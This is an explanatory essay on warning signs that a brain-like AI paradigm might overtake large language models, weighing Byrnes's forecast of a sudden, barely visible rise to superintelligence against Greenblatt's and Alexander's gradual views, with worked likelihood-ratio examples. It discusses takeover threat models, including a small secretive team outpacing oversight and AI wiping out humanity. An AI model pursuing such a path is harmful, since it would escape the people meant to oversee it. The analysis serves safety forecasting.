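# Signs that a new AI paradigm is overtaking large language models, and how each sign can mislead

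## What a signpost can show, and what would count as overtaking

Most leading general-purpose AI systems in 2026 are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then refine with further training. Today's models also handle images and use software tools. Some researchers doubt that this line of development will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and do the full range of human intellectual work. They expect AGI to come from a different learning algorithm, perhaps one that works like the brain's. If they are right, people outside the laboratories would want signs that help them notice the change as it happens. How useful a sign is depends on how LLMs themselves improve and on what counts as overtaking them.

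### How developers build an LLM, and what they scale

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually comes next more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not been trained to be useful to anyone.

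Developers then refine the base model. They may train it further on worked examples of what they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training program rewards good attempts, making similar ones more likely. Human raters judge the attempts when quality is a matter of taste, while an automatic check can judge answers in mathematics and code. Results can also improve after training has ended. So-called reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and whoever runs them can often get better answers by using more computation when the model is answering.

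Scaling means improving a system mainly by adding compute (the quantity of calculation), data and parameters to a known method. For about a decade this mostly meant bigger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from the refining stage and from extra computation at answer time. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes a shift from scaling the compute used for pretraining to scaling the compute used for running the model. A stall in pretraining would therefore not necessarily mean the end of the LLM era, because LLMs could keep improving by other routes.

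### A rival that does not live by scale

A non-scaling paradigm gets its advantage mainly from a different learning algorithm, which lets it reach the same ability with far less compute or data. The best-known candidate is brain-like AGI, meaning general AI built on learning algorithms that work like those of the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) predicts that superintelligence will come this way. He thinks LLMs are the wrong class of algorithm and will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. He also hopes that the people working on brain-like algorithms keep failing at least until there is a much better plan for making the result safe.

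The word "non-scaling" can mislead, because brain-like AGI would still be machine learning running on chips, and its owners could still buy more chips. It would differ from LLMs in how much ability it gets from a given amount of compute or data. Byrnes points out that this rate already varies between known methods. In measurements from 2020, transformers, the design behind today's LLMs, followed a different curve from LSTMs, an older kind of network, when researchers plotted the quality of their text prediction against the number of parameters. Byrnes goes much further in guessing that a human-level system could train from scratch on something like one consumer graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that LLM training used in 2022.

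The LSTM comparison supports the general point that the curve depends on the algorithm. It is not evidence for the factor of a thousand, which rests on Byrnes's reading of what the brain computes. He also offers the human cortex as proof that such an algorithm exists, while conceding that nobody knows how the cortex works and that simulations of the current theories are unimpressive toys. Such a proof doesn't indicate when researchers might discover the algorithm.

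### Three events that people call overtaking

"Overtaking" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may be no evidence at all for another.

A rival that wins on one test has overtaken large language models only in the weakest sense, since much of what goes into winning may be human preparation. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made this argument about game-playing programs in *How to Know if Artificial Intelligence Is About to Destroy Civilization* (2020). He credited AlphaGo's victories over human Go champions to the DeepMind team that framed the problem and designed the solution. AlphaZero learned to play world-class Go in a few hours, but in his view it had barely widened its scope since 2017. A win shows that a method can do one task, and it takes tests on other tasks to show how far the ability reaches.

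A rival can also improve faster from a lower level. Suppose a new system has an eighth of the best LLM's ability and doubles that ability every six months, while the LLM takes a year to double. The LLM's eightfold lead then halves each year, and the new system draws level after three years. An early observer would most like to detect this faster improvement, because it happens while the new system is still behind. But the forecast assumes that both rates hold, and a new system's first gains are often easy, since its builders can borrow fixes that the rest of the field has already worked out.

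Finally, a rival can replace LLMs as the most capable general system, as believers in brain-like AGI predict. No single benchmark could establish this, and although broad comparisons across many kinds of work could, they would come too late to serve as an early sign.

Four candidate signs bear on these events unequally:

- **Small systems matching frontier models on novel puzzles.** (Frontier models are the most capable general models available at a given date.) This is a win on one test, and without results elsewhere nothing more follows from it.
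- **Human-like sample efficiency**, meaning that a system learns from about as little experience as a person needs. This bears on faster improvement. A learner that gets more out of each example climbs more steeply per example, though not necessarily per year.
- **Fast results from companies that build brain-inspired AI.** These also bear on faster improvement, and more directly, provided that a company publishes a series of comparable results. One announcement gives a level and no rate.
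- **Falling returns to pretraining.** This sign concerns LLMs alone. It makes replacement more likely, because a rival has a slower target to catch, but it can appear when no rival exists.

### Putting a number on a sign

A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that should be more likely if a shift is under way than if it is not. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation given a shift, divided by its probability given no shift. To update the probability of a shift, one converts it to odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. If ordinary progress in LLMs would have produced a result just as often, the ratio is 1, and even a spectacular result should not change anyone's belief about a shift.

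The numbers in this example are invented. An observer gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that some non-scaling method is now improving faster than LLMs. She has named a sign that would appear with probability 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. Out of 1,000 worlds that fit what she knows, the hypothesis is true in 100, and the sign appears in 60 of those. It also appears in 270 of the 900 worlds where the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is therefore true in 60 of the 330 worlds with the sign, so seeing it should raise her estimate from 10% to 60/330, or about 18%.

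| What the observer learns | Probability given a shift | Probability given no shift | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | about 18% |
| The sign appears, but an audit weakens it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | about 12% |
| The sign stays absent | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | about 6% |

An audit can weaken a sign this much because it changes the estimate of how likely the sign is to appear without a shift. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems. If the sign was a small model with a high score, and the audit finds that the model learned from a frontier LLM's answers, then its size is no evidence of a better algorithm,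 because the score relied on the LLM's large-scale training.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, though people watching for warning signs tend to forget this. The more reliably a shift would produce the sign, the more strongly its absence counts against a shift. If the developers of a new algorithm would probably keep their results secret, the sign is less likely to appear even during a shift, so its absence is weaker evidence against one.

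Suppose a second sign then appears, and that on its own it also has a ratio of 2. The two ratios can be multiplied to get 4, which would raise the belief from 10% to 31%, only if the signs are independent of each other both in worlds with a shift and in worlds without one. Often they will not be. For example, a single new technique for learning more from a few examples might produce both a high puzzle score and an impressive figure for sample efficiency, and LLM builders could use it too. The correct multiplier for the second sign is its likelihood ratio *given that the first has already appeared*. If the technique makes the second sign very likely either way, with a probability of, say, 0.9 given a shift and 0.8 without one, the multiplier is only 1.125 and the belief ends at 20%. If the two signs always arrive together, the second adds nothing and the belief stays at 18%.

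This arithmetic works only if the observer fixes a threshold before the result is known. "Small systems do well on puzzles" has no probability under either hypothesis until someone specifies how small, how well and on which puzzles. An observer who decides afterwards what counts as striking is in effect watching many signs at once. With twenty benchmarks, each carrying an independent 5% chance of a fluke win by a small system, the chance of at least one fluke is 64%. So even if a shift guaranteed a win somewhere, "a small system won somewhere" could not have a likelihood ratio above about 1.6. It is just as harmful to raise the bar whenever a system clears it, because then no sign can ever appear.

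### Earlier lists of warning signs

The idea of naming signs in advance has a short history in AI. In the 2020 article that dismissed Go as evidence, Etzioni proposed "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. He named four developments that would warn of human-level AI:

- programs that formulate their own learning problems, as a person does who decides to get better at parallel parking and works out how;
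- self-driving cars at human level;
- AI doctors able to handle the wide range of a physician's work, beyond reading scans;
- programs that pass limited versions of the Turing test, for instance by holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

He left out the full Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person, because passing it would mean human-level AI had already arrived.

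Six years later, the list mainly shows how hard it is to score. Etzioni's example of failure in conversation was Amazon's assistant Alexa, which had no answer when he told it that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag and asked what to do. Most experts now agree that AI can converse fluently in many languages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Diagnostic systems are more accurate than physicians in some simulated settings, but they lack the reliability that real clinics require. Etzioni set no threshold for the doctor canary, so there is no settled answer to whether it has died.

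The conversation canary has a further defect as a sign of a new paradigm, though Etzioni proposed it to answer a different question. LLMs have already triggered it. A sign that general AI is getting closer may provide almost no evidence about which algorithm is bringing it closer (a likelihood ratio near 1).

The same limit applies to the most careful proposal of this kind. *Artificial Canaries* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, 2021) sets out a method for deriving warning signs, instead of relying on one person's judgement as Etzioni did. Researchers first ask experts for milestones on the way to some event. The experts then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The warning signs, or canaries, are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or form a bottleneck in front of something important.

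To try out the method, they chose as their event the creation of a machine that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. They drew on earlier interviews in which 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields had named the main limitations of current machine learning, and turned each limitation into a milestone. Three candidates stood out on the resulting map. The first was the ability to form abstract representations that keep features separate and can fill the same role with different contents. The second was flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge. The third was the ability to posit things that are not directly visible in images, such as numbers or intentions.

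The experts supplied only the milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and call the map far from definitive, so the three canaries are best read as hypotheses. The map is still useful because it shows common causes. For example, it shows abstract representations underpinning grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. An observer who saw progress on all four might count four signs when a single advance in abstract representations had produced them all.

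They also recommend a low bar for what counts as a canary, because some wasted monitoring is better than a missed warning. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to watch, but it doesn't justify believing more than the likelihood ratio allows. An observer can consistently keep a close watch on a sign that has only moved her estimate from 10% to 12%. Flexible memory would trigger that canary whether it appeared in an LLM or in a copy of the cortex. To tell a new paradigm from a better LLM, she has to look at how much compute and data went into the system and which part of it produced the ability.

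A warning is also of little use without time to act on it. Etzioni promised "ample time" between the first dead canary and human-level AI, enough to design off-switches and draw red lines. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* (2020) agreed that several of these canaries would mean human-level AI was close, but objected that waiting for them to die before preparing would therefore be too late. Cremer and Whittlestone's method assumes a delay, though they grant that in some cases one breakthrough could lead very quickly to the next. Byrnes expects almost no delay for a brain-like successor.

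## The view that a successor would give little warning

Byrnes expects the algorithm that replaces LLMs to look unimportant until shortly before it produces superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that going from seemingly unimportant AI to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of calendar time. Fifteen researchers could do thirty person-years of work in two years, so even at his high estimates the project would be small enough for outsiders to miss. He contrasts this with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which LLM developers need millions of person-years to make the same progress.

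### Why most of the work would come before anyone noticed

Byrnes first argues that the algorithm behind general intelligence must be fairly simple. He takes the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to be a single learning algorithm, spread over about 100 million similar units, that begins with random connections and learns everything from vision to running a company. Even if he is wrong about the cortex, the design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome. That design changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets.

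One reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, asked in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* why the cortex should be the part that matters. LLMs have nothing equivalent to those deeper areas, so AGI might be an LLM with extra parts. If so, the advance would probably show up in LLM products, which people already watch. Byrnes thinks LLM developers either already know about the other parts or have no use for them. His view is a judgement about neuroscience that the existence of brains does not settle.

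His second step is to guess that one graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and to finish training in a couple of weeks. These figures are consistent with his factor of a thousand. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, at a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would take 23 days to do that many. Byrnes does not defend the factor in the essay. If it is right, tens of thousands of people would be able to train such a system.

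The third step concerns how a system gets its first useful abilities. LLMs get theirs by imitating human text, which works quickly but, in Byrnes's view, can't take them beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would learn from people without copying them as directly, much as someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand asks what it means instead of repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes expects that an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never produce grammar.

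He therefore compares the successor to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took very little more. He argues that for a system that learns this way, becoming "relevant at all" is most of the work of reaching superintelligence. He calls a paradigm relevant once many people believe it will soon lead to AGI, or use it widely for intellectual work, or see it produce visibly impressive results. LLMs passed this threshold long ago. Any later obstacle he can imagine would already have stopped a brain-like system from reaching the threshold, because to get there it must use language and do useful work that LLMs cannot. Past that point, developers could add neurons, speed the system up and make copies. They could also search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for any tricks they were missing.

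Each improvement in LLMs also raises the level a rival must reach before anyone notices it, because a newcomer gets attention by doing what LLMs can't. A learning system that would have astonished people in 2019 might seem like a toy in 2026.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that no serious obstacle remains after the threshold. Byrnes supports it mainly by saying that he cannot think of one, and another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* complained that the controversial claims rest on his intuition alone. AlphaZero doesn't provide the missing evidence, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each result. A system learning to run a company gets slower and more ambiguous feedback. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also disputes the claim, because he expects weaker versions of the new paradigm to come first and to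 blend with LLMs.

### Did evolution leave working halfway stages?

Evolution gives a more specific reason to expect warning. It works by small changes that usually spread only if they help the animals that carry them, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. If so, researchers who rebuild it should also pass through versions that partly work, and outsiders should be able to see those versions improve. But the reader who raised this objection admitted that one late innovation could have supplied most of the value, even if every earlier one helped a little.

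A second reader replied that copying a machine is different from inventing it. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines, all of which ran. Someone who takes a modern engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain might likewise reach the critical part last. A rat's brain may also already contain every basic insight. Evolution would still have had to grow more blood vessels and hold off brain cancer to get from rats to humans, while a programmer could change one number and buy more chips.

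These replies show that a sudden start is possible, but not that it is likely. Researchers choose the order in which they copy the parts, and they have good reason to choose one that lets them test something along the way. Byrnes's own reply is stronger because it doesn't require the system to do nothing until the last part is in place. He accepts that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well, but he claims that the bad versions will do nothing LLMs cannot already do, and so will stay below the threshold.

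The disagreement is then about who would notice the halfway stages, rather than whether they exist. In evolution, each stage only had to outcompete rival animals, while a commercial product has to outcompete LLMs. A program that learned as flexibly as a rat would be worthless to almost every customer, but a specialist might recognise it as a great advance. The evolution objection therefore gives some reason to expect signs that specialists could catch, and much less reason to expect signs in sales or headlines.

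### What the history of LLMs adds

In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to the essay pointing to his later post on how LLMs became more efficient, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026). The post describes two schools of thought. According to the first, people who try to do something in machine learning soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. According to the second, they still have thousands of person-years of small improvements ahead, which together raise efficiency by several orders of magnitude. If the second school is right, a new paradigm would be inefficient for years, perhaps running on large and visible clusters of chips. Byrnes leans towards the first, which fits a new paradigm rising suddenly.

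Byrnes's main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). An earlier estimate held that training efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran small-scale ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time, and could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimate that innovations they did not test contributed less than another factor of 10. Byrnes attributes most of the remainder to a few changes that help more as models grow, above all the move from LSTMs to transformers. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 together contributed less than a factor of 10.

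Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that this drop might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and only 5 from better learning algorithms. He chose these factors to show that his account could be right and did not measure them separately.

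Other figures seem to suggest the opposite. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. That estimate includes post-training and covers models catching up to a level that others had already reached. Some of the gain may therefore come from distillation, which Byrnes counts as better data. He expects that a brain-like system would not depend on training data in that way.

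Even if Byrnes's accounting is correct, it gives the forecast little support. He says that he wrote the post quickly, is no expert on the subject, and does not regard the analogy as strong evidence either way. *Foom & Doom 1* also includes a fact from the same history that counts against a short warning, which is that LLMs took five years to get from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, in public view. Byrnes answers that those years went partly into building data centres and training a large workforce, which he says the next paradigm will not need. That answer depends on his guess about compute, the number he defends least, and so does much of the case for a short warning.

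### What an observer would see, sign by sign

Byrnes expects that, until the threshold, the successor will exist as toy models described in arXiv papers and GitHub code. Its builders would have little reason to sell it. Training would cost so little that they wouldn't need revenue to pay for chips, and their engineers could make the next version much better in the time it took to prepare the current one for customers. He also doubts that the builders would use it much themselves. Outsiders would then see no deployment, little revenue and no giant data centre, though he allows that an early version might make money in robotics.

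The research would often be public, but the right paper would be hard to pick out from the many that lead nowhere. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025, Byrnes wrote that the winning approach may have been discovered ten or more years ago. Nobody has heard of most of the candidates because they don't yet do anything impressive.

This affects each of the four candidate signs:

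- **Puzzle scores.** A small system could match frontier models on novel puzzles before the threshold, but so could a dead end. Byrnes compares the successor's standing just before superintelligence to that of probabilistic programming today, a niche method that beats a few benchmarks while most people ignore it.
- **Sample efficiency.** A finished brain-like system would have it, but an unfinished one might show it only on toy tasks, where it would be hard to tell from methods that never grow into anything larger.
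- **Company results.** A gap of two years or less leaves little time for a brain-inspired company to publish a series of comparable results, and the company may prefer to publish none.
- **Returns to pretraining.** If these fall, Byrnes's doubts about LLMs gain support, but the date of the successor stays as uncertain as before. In 2025 he put it at probably 5 to 25 years away.

Test results would also go out of date quickly. A system that keeps learning may fail a test of some skill and later learn that skill, so a low score would be a poor guide to what it could do a month later.

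### Whether any observation could count against him

If Byrnes is right, the absence of signs is very weak evidence against a shift. For example, an observer might think there is a 10% chance that the kind of successor he describes is already in development. If, to use invented numbers, she has a 95% chance of seeing no clear sign this year when it is in development and a 98% chance when it isn't, a year without signs lowers her estimate only to 9.7%. Such a year doesn't support Byrnes's view either, because she would also expect to see no signs if no successor were coming.

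Parts of the forecast can still be tested, because it combines several claims. One is his claim that LLMs will never reach superintelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* gives the example that no LLM will write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. An LLM that did so would prove him wrong. Each year without such a company is consistent with his claim but can't prove it, since he says "never".

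In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes proposed an untried experiment that could be run much sooner. Researchers would train an LLM on data with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then give it textbooks on the subject to consult while it answered questions that go beyond them. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, because its weights stay fixed while it reads and it has only a limited number of processing steps for each new word to make sense of concepts that build on one another. Another participant replied that the model could get more sequential steps by writing explanations for itself and reading them back, and that reinforcement learning might teach it to do this well. If the model passed, Byrnes would lose one of his reasons for thinking that LLMs' abilities will remain limited. But his argument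 does not cover systems that keep updating an LLM's weights as they go, so a product that learned that way would not show whether he is right.

By July 2026 Byrnes was more cautious about what his view predicts. In the discussion of his *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he still held that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs never will, but he called it "tricky" to turn this into concrete predictions. He was confident that LLMs could not wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He only leaned towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity without surviving afterwards themselves. He saw no conflict between his view and the new mathematical results that LLMs had produced, because mathematicians could understand the results with concepts they already had. By that reasoning, it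 would count against his view if an LLM built a large body of new concepts that experts needed years to learn, but not if LLMs just kept producing new theorems.

All of this tests Byrnes's view of LLMs. If an LLM built the company, a successor would be less necessary, but only an actual successor can test how suddenly one could rise. Byrnes would be wrong about the gap if a non-LLM system began to use language and solve problems that LLMs can't, and large teams then spent five years on it without reaching superintelligence. If he is right, the evidence will arrive two years or less before superintelligence.

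### Signs that arrive too late

Byrnes says it is a terrible model to start preparing for AGI when the time left equals the time preparation takes, because nobody will know either number until it is too late. He suspects that people do something worse and wait until AGI feels close. If that feeling comes from obvious signs, such as a new kind of system that uses language and solves problems LLMs can't, he expects 0 to 2 years to remain. A safety programme that needed five years would then start at least three years late. Developers could not recover much of that time by going slowly, since he estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that a group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could extend the final stage by months at best.

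Byrnes's alternative is to respond to candidate paradigms while they are still proposals. In 2022 the AI researcher Yann LeCun published a plan for machine intelligence that did not rely on LLMs. Byrnes wrote a reply arguing that the plan's safety problem was unsolved, even though he thinks LeCun's programme is unlikely to lead to AGI. This approach takes a lot of work, since there are many such proposals and most will fail. It also requires people who can judge a toy model by how it learns, well before its results are impressive.

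## The view that a successor would arrive gradually and be absorbed

Ryan Greenblatt, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that something other than LLMs may lead to superintelligence. In comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he argued that a poor version of any new paradigm would come before a good one. Developers could combine it with LLMs, and it would probably first work on a very large cluster of chips. Outsiders would then have time to notice it early, though they might mistake it for another improvement to products they already used.

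In 2025 he gave about a 3% chance to something close to Byrnes's scenario, in which a team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance to a milder surprise, a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. If AGI comes before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that LLMs will have been the main route to it, but he says his expectation of gradual change does not depend heavily on that estimate.

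### A poor version first, on a large cluster

Byrnes challenged his critics to name something that could hold a new paradigm back after it became impressive and before it became superintelligent. Greenblatt suggests efficiency. An early system might already beat people at some specific tasks but need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. He expects the algorithmic work needed to close this gap to take a while, and he doubts that the neuroscience literature would let researchers close it all at once. He adds that even a simple idea can take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but developing it took many years of research.

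Another reader suggested that the brain might use some 20 innovations, each hard to find. A few of them might produce an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or no better than an unskilled worker, and finding the rest would take a lot more work.

Another comment in the discussion estimated the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, a system a thousand times less efficient than a human would cost about $200 million to train. Few organisations can spend that on one training run, and outsiders already watch most of them. If Greenblatt is right about efficiency, the first impressive version would therefore probably come from a large laboratory. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will use a much bigger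 cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

Greenblatt needs the weak first version to do something useful and to stay weak for a while. It is not enough that a weak version comes first, because that is true of almost every invention. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile almost sustained one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but these were not just slower aeroplanes. Greenblatt's efficiency argument gives a reason to expect both conditions to hold, but the factor of a thousand is an illustration, and he has no measurement of how inefficient a first version would be.

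He also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual change, with a likelihood ratio of about 2. That would lower a 10% belief in a sudden start to about 5%, and a 90% belief only to 82%. Even this may be too large an update against Byrnes's view, because he thinks investors are funding the wrong algorithm. The spending is stronger evidence against older forecasts that AI would have little economic effect until the very end.

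### What the record in Go implies

Byrnes had used AlphaZero to argue that going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond it takes little extra work. Greenblatt tried to measure how much. He expresses ability in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's abilities spread around the average. A Go player 2 SD above the median is better than about 98% of players.

He looked at one training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40, the program improved from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 SD while its total training compute grew a little less than threefold, which suggests roughly 4 SD for every tenfold increase. He widened this estimate to 2 to 4 SD because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, for instance because the network's size may not suit every stage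 of training.

Greenblatt then put a skilled player 2 SD above the median and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5 SD, which is 3 SD beyond the best human. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 4 SD, the program needs 10^(5.5/4), or about 24 times more compute, to cover the 5.5 SD between them. If each adds 2 SD, it needs 10^(5.5/2), or about 560 times more. He rounds the range to 30 to 300 times, and remarks that this is small in some ways and not so small in others.

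He expects slower gains from general AI. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), he estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) per tenfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra chips. GPT-4 scored about 1 SD higher than GPT-3.5 on exams such as the LSAT, with perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute. In competitive programming, the reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about 1 SD higher than the model before. He bases a third estimate on the correlation between people's brain size and IQ.

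| Basis of the estimate | SD gained per tenfold increase | Increase needed for 5.5 SD |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs on exams and contests | about 1.2 | about 38,000 times |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 24 to 560 times |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 8 to 560 times |

The last column applies the Go calculation to all three estimates. It overstates the first figure somewhat, because Greenblatt assumes that developers would use part of each increase to run more copies at higher speed.

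How gradual the rise looks depends on which row is used. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute was growing about 15-fold a year. At that pace, a 38,000-fold increase takes almost four years, while the Go range takes 14 to 28 months, close to Byrnes's upper limit of two years. Byrnes would say that LLM exam results are the wrong guide to a brain-like system, and the brain-size row does seem more relevant to one. Greenblatt can easily imagine gains of 4 to 6 SD per tenfold increase, fast enough to pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks.

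Even these time estimates assume that compute grows at the usual pace. If the first impressive version ran on ten chips, its owners could rent 560 times as many without waiting for any research. Greenblatt concedes that compute could grow quickly while data centres built for LLMs are already available. His forecast is most likely to hold if the first version already needs most of the chips its developer can get.

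### Whether the new method would mix with LLMs

Greenblatt also thinks developers could speed up a brain-like system's early progress by giving it far more imitation than a human brain uses. He suggests using something like 10²⁶ operations to train it to imitate the best available data. The system would then become useful while its underlying algorithm was still weak, and people would notice it sooner.

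Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a module installed in Alice's brain makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. He expects the module to get in the way of her learning. Being able to *predict* what Bob would say would help her, but he counts that as a different kind of learning, because it doesn't make her say it too. If developers insisted on imitation anyway, he would expect a system no better than an LLM. That wouldn't contradict his forecast, which covers only the period after a system starts doing impressive things that LLMs cannot.

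Greenblatt replied that LLMs get more from imitation than this argument implies, since training on miscellaneous code makes them better in many other contexts. He also pointed out that the brain's algorithm doesn't need to be able to use imitation data if engineers can find some way to use that data. This is a fair reply, because developers have no reason to copy the brain faithfully if a less faithful copy works better. But it follows only that they would try the mixture. Nobody can test whether it would beat both LLMs and the pure version until the algorithm exists.

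The other way to build a hybrid is to add parts of the brain's design to an LLM. Byrnes expects little from this, because he thinks LLM developers already use whatever helps them, such as supervised learning, and lack only the cortex's algorithm. If he is right, early hybrids would still lack that essential algorithm, and their success would not be a sign that the successor he predicts is arriving.

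Byrnes and Greenblatt came closest to agreeing when Byrnes offered a looser comparison with Go, which he called imperfect. LLMs might correspond to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played quite well, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt observed that LLMs would then automate a substantial share of human work first, and that the new paradigm would overtake the best humans over a year or two with vast computing resources. That scenario is very different from one in which the new paradigm needs only one graphics card in a basement.

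### What laboratories would do if scaling stalled

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bases a similar forecast on how AI companies behave. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he argues that new paradigms have succeeded in the past by letting scaling continue after an old method stopped turning extra compute into better results. He thinks LLMs still improve with more compute, so the leading laboratories have no reason to risk a change. If LLMs stopped improving this way, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried alternatives they already had. Progress would then resume from where LLMs had stopped, at the same rate.

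The laboratories seem interested in alternatives. According to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a room of students that he would bet on another new architecture bringing as big a gain as transformers brought over LSTMs. Acting on such a bet is far more expensive. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, one trader on the question *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* bet on transformers because he would be surprised if laboratories paid for a large training run on a new design. Alexander's account fits both attitudes, since he expects companies to keep alternatives in reserve until they need them.

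A few months might be long enough to scale up a method that already works, but a toy model with an unsolved problem could need years. Alexander also does not explain why progress should resume at the old rate. Transformers followed a different curve from LSTMs, and a successor could follow a steeper one. He points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the industry would not have to repeat. Skipping that work would shorten the delay, but it would also remove much of what made the rise of LLMs slow enough to watch.

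Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate when a new paradigm might arrive. Under this rule of thumb, the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an equally revolutionary advance. He expects to wait sixteen years for an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. He sees a 25% chance that the first will arrive within three years, and the same chance that the second will arrive within five.

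Alexander doesn't show his calculation, but a common version of the law gives the same results. It assumes that today is equally likely to fall anywhere between one breakthrough and the next. If *a* years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next comes within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). With *a* = 9, the chance is 50% at nine years and 25% at three. With *a* = 16, it reaches 25% after five years and four months. The formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for a breakthrough like the transformer, and more than 48 years for one like deep learning. The shorter waits are enough for Alexander to answer people who dismiss AGI as distant because it needs a new paradigm, but a forecaster has to consider the longer ones too.

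The result depends heavily on which past advance one starts from. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024 and the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967. The formula gives a 25% chance within eight months if AGI needs only another advance like chain-of-thought reasoning, but within almost twenty years if it needs one as basic as the multi-layer perceptron. The two sides mostly disagree about which kind of advance AGI needs, and Lindy's law cannot settle that.

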